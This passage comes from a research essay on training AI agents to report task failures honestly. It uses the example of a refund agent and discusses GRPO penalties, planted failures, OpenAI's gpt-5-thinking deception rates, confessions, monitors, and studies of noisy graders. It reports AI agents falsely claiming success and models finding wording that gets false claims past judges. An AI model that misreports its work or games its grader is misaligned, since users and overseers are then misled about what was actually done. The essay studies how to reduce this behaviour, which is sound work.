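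A shop that audits 5 per cent of refunds would need a penalty between the last two. The comparison is loose because every wrong answer in the puzzles received the penalty, whereas a random audit would rarely impose it. Still, penalties of this size make training harder to control.

Describing the penalty to a model does not replace training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, even though they got more than 10 per cent wrong.

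A reward for honesty also has no effect if the agent never says anything honest. On open-ended maths problems, Granite's answer was "I don't know" only 0.03 per cent of the time before training with the reward, and never afterwards. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which a random 30 per cent of the answers were "I don't know". This training, combined with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, halved the wrong answers but also reduced correct answers by about 10 percentage points.

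GRPO makes the problem worse because it also divides rewards by their spread within the group. If the agent claims success in all eight attempts and the grader catches three false claims, a penalty of 15 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty matters only if the agent admits failure in some attempts.

### Training on broken tools and impossible tasks

If nobody can check whether a task succeeded, a trainer can replace it with a task that is certain to fail. The grader can then mark any claim of success as false without an outside record.

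OpenAI used this method for GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks without the necessary network or hardware. In others, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, or removed something essential from the request, such as an image. It then compared the model with o3:

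| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The improvements are large, but the two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from it. The first three tests also closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark, which suggests that the habit of admitting failure only partly carries over to new situations.

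OpenAI also used a monitor to read the models' reasoning in conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. In a separate test, 81 per cent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive conversations. The deception rates are better evidence of a change in ordinary use, although the monitor compared reasoning with responses and did not check outside records. The training tasks did not need real external effects, because OpenAI had built the obstacles.

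Planting failures could take much less work than auditing. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refunds fail on their own, and the trainer plants 20 more failures that look the same to the agent. Half of the failures the agent sees are then planted, so the trainer catches at least half of its false claims. That is above the 40 per cent needed for honesty when h = 0.2 and c = 1. To catch half of them with random audits, the trainer would have to trace about 500 refunds. The method works only if the agent sees the failure and cannot tell it was planted, so it does not help with a refund that fails at the bank days later.

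Training should reward reports that are useful as well as honest. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 100 tasks in which the tool's failure is fixed in advance. It scores both whether the agent makes unsupported claims and whether it still offers helpful next steps. A rule tying the agent's claims to its evidence was associated with far fewer false reports, and most responses remained useful. The benchmark tests agents rather than training them, but a trainer could use both scores to avoid rewarding an agent that simply gives up.

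In OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, the model gives its main answer and then writes a report about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this confession separately and only for honesty, so an admission does not reduce the reward for the main answer. An agent that has falsely claimed to have issued a refund therefore loses no reward by admitting it afterwards. But the grader still has to judge whether the confession is honest, and without a record of the refund, that is no easier than judging the original claim. The main answer may also keep earning rewards for false claims, so a shop would have to read the confession before relying on the message to the customer.

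### How much grader error training can absorb

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with a grader that sometimes accepts bad attempts and rejects good ones. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends only on the share of good attempts the grader accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. For claims, this difference is (1 − f) − (1 − q), or q − f. Bad attempts die out if it is positive, with grading errors only slowing this down, and take over if it is negative. When they trained a small model to write Python with artificial grading errors, learning reversed at the predicted point.

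A grader that accepts every claim has q = f = 0, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer true claims to false ones. A better grader can get worse during training. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may change as the model learns, and q falls if the agent discovers wording that gets false claims past a judge.

The results of two experiments seem to conflict on how much grading error is tolerable. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple programming problems and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 20 per cent of groups inverted, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score with correct results. It lost about two points at 30 per cent and did much worse at 40 per cent. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true losses at the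 lower rates could be larger.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a claim that models can learn maths even from entirely wrong answer keys. At least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After Zhu and Kang removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers was 8 to 10 per cent less accurate than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded for any answer in the right format. Rewarding format alone is much like accepting every claim of success. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a set of database questions. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

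The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 per cent when only 10 per cent of the answers were wrong. The two studies also used different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so the model could not learn to exploit them. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys, which repeat the same error every time, and took them from the model's own mistakes, which training then reinforced.

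False claims of completion probably resemble the wrong answer key more than random noise, because a judge that accepts a confident closing message will accept it in every run. Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the real tests with language-model judges. The model's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge's scores kept rising while performance on the real tests fell. The researchers trained only one model with each judge and did not establish how the smaller judge went wrong.

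These experiments used code, maths, science questions and database queries, all of which a grader can check again. Composer's training came closest to external effects, since its edits changed users' code, but Cursor could see whether users kept those edits. For refunds, the trainer would need to keep a small set of runs with confirmed outcomes out of training. If the agent's rewards rise while its reports on those runs become less accurate, the grader is training it to make false claims.
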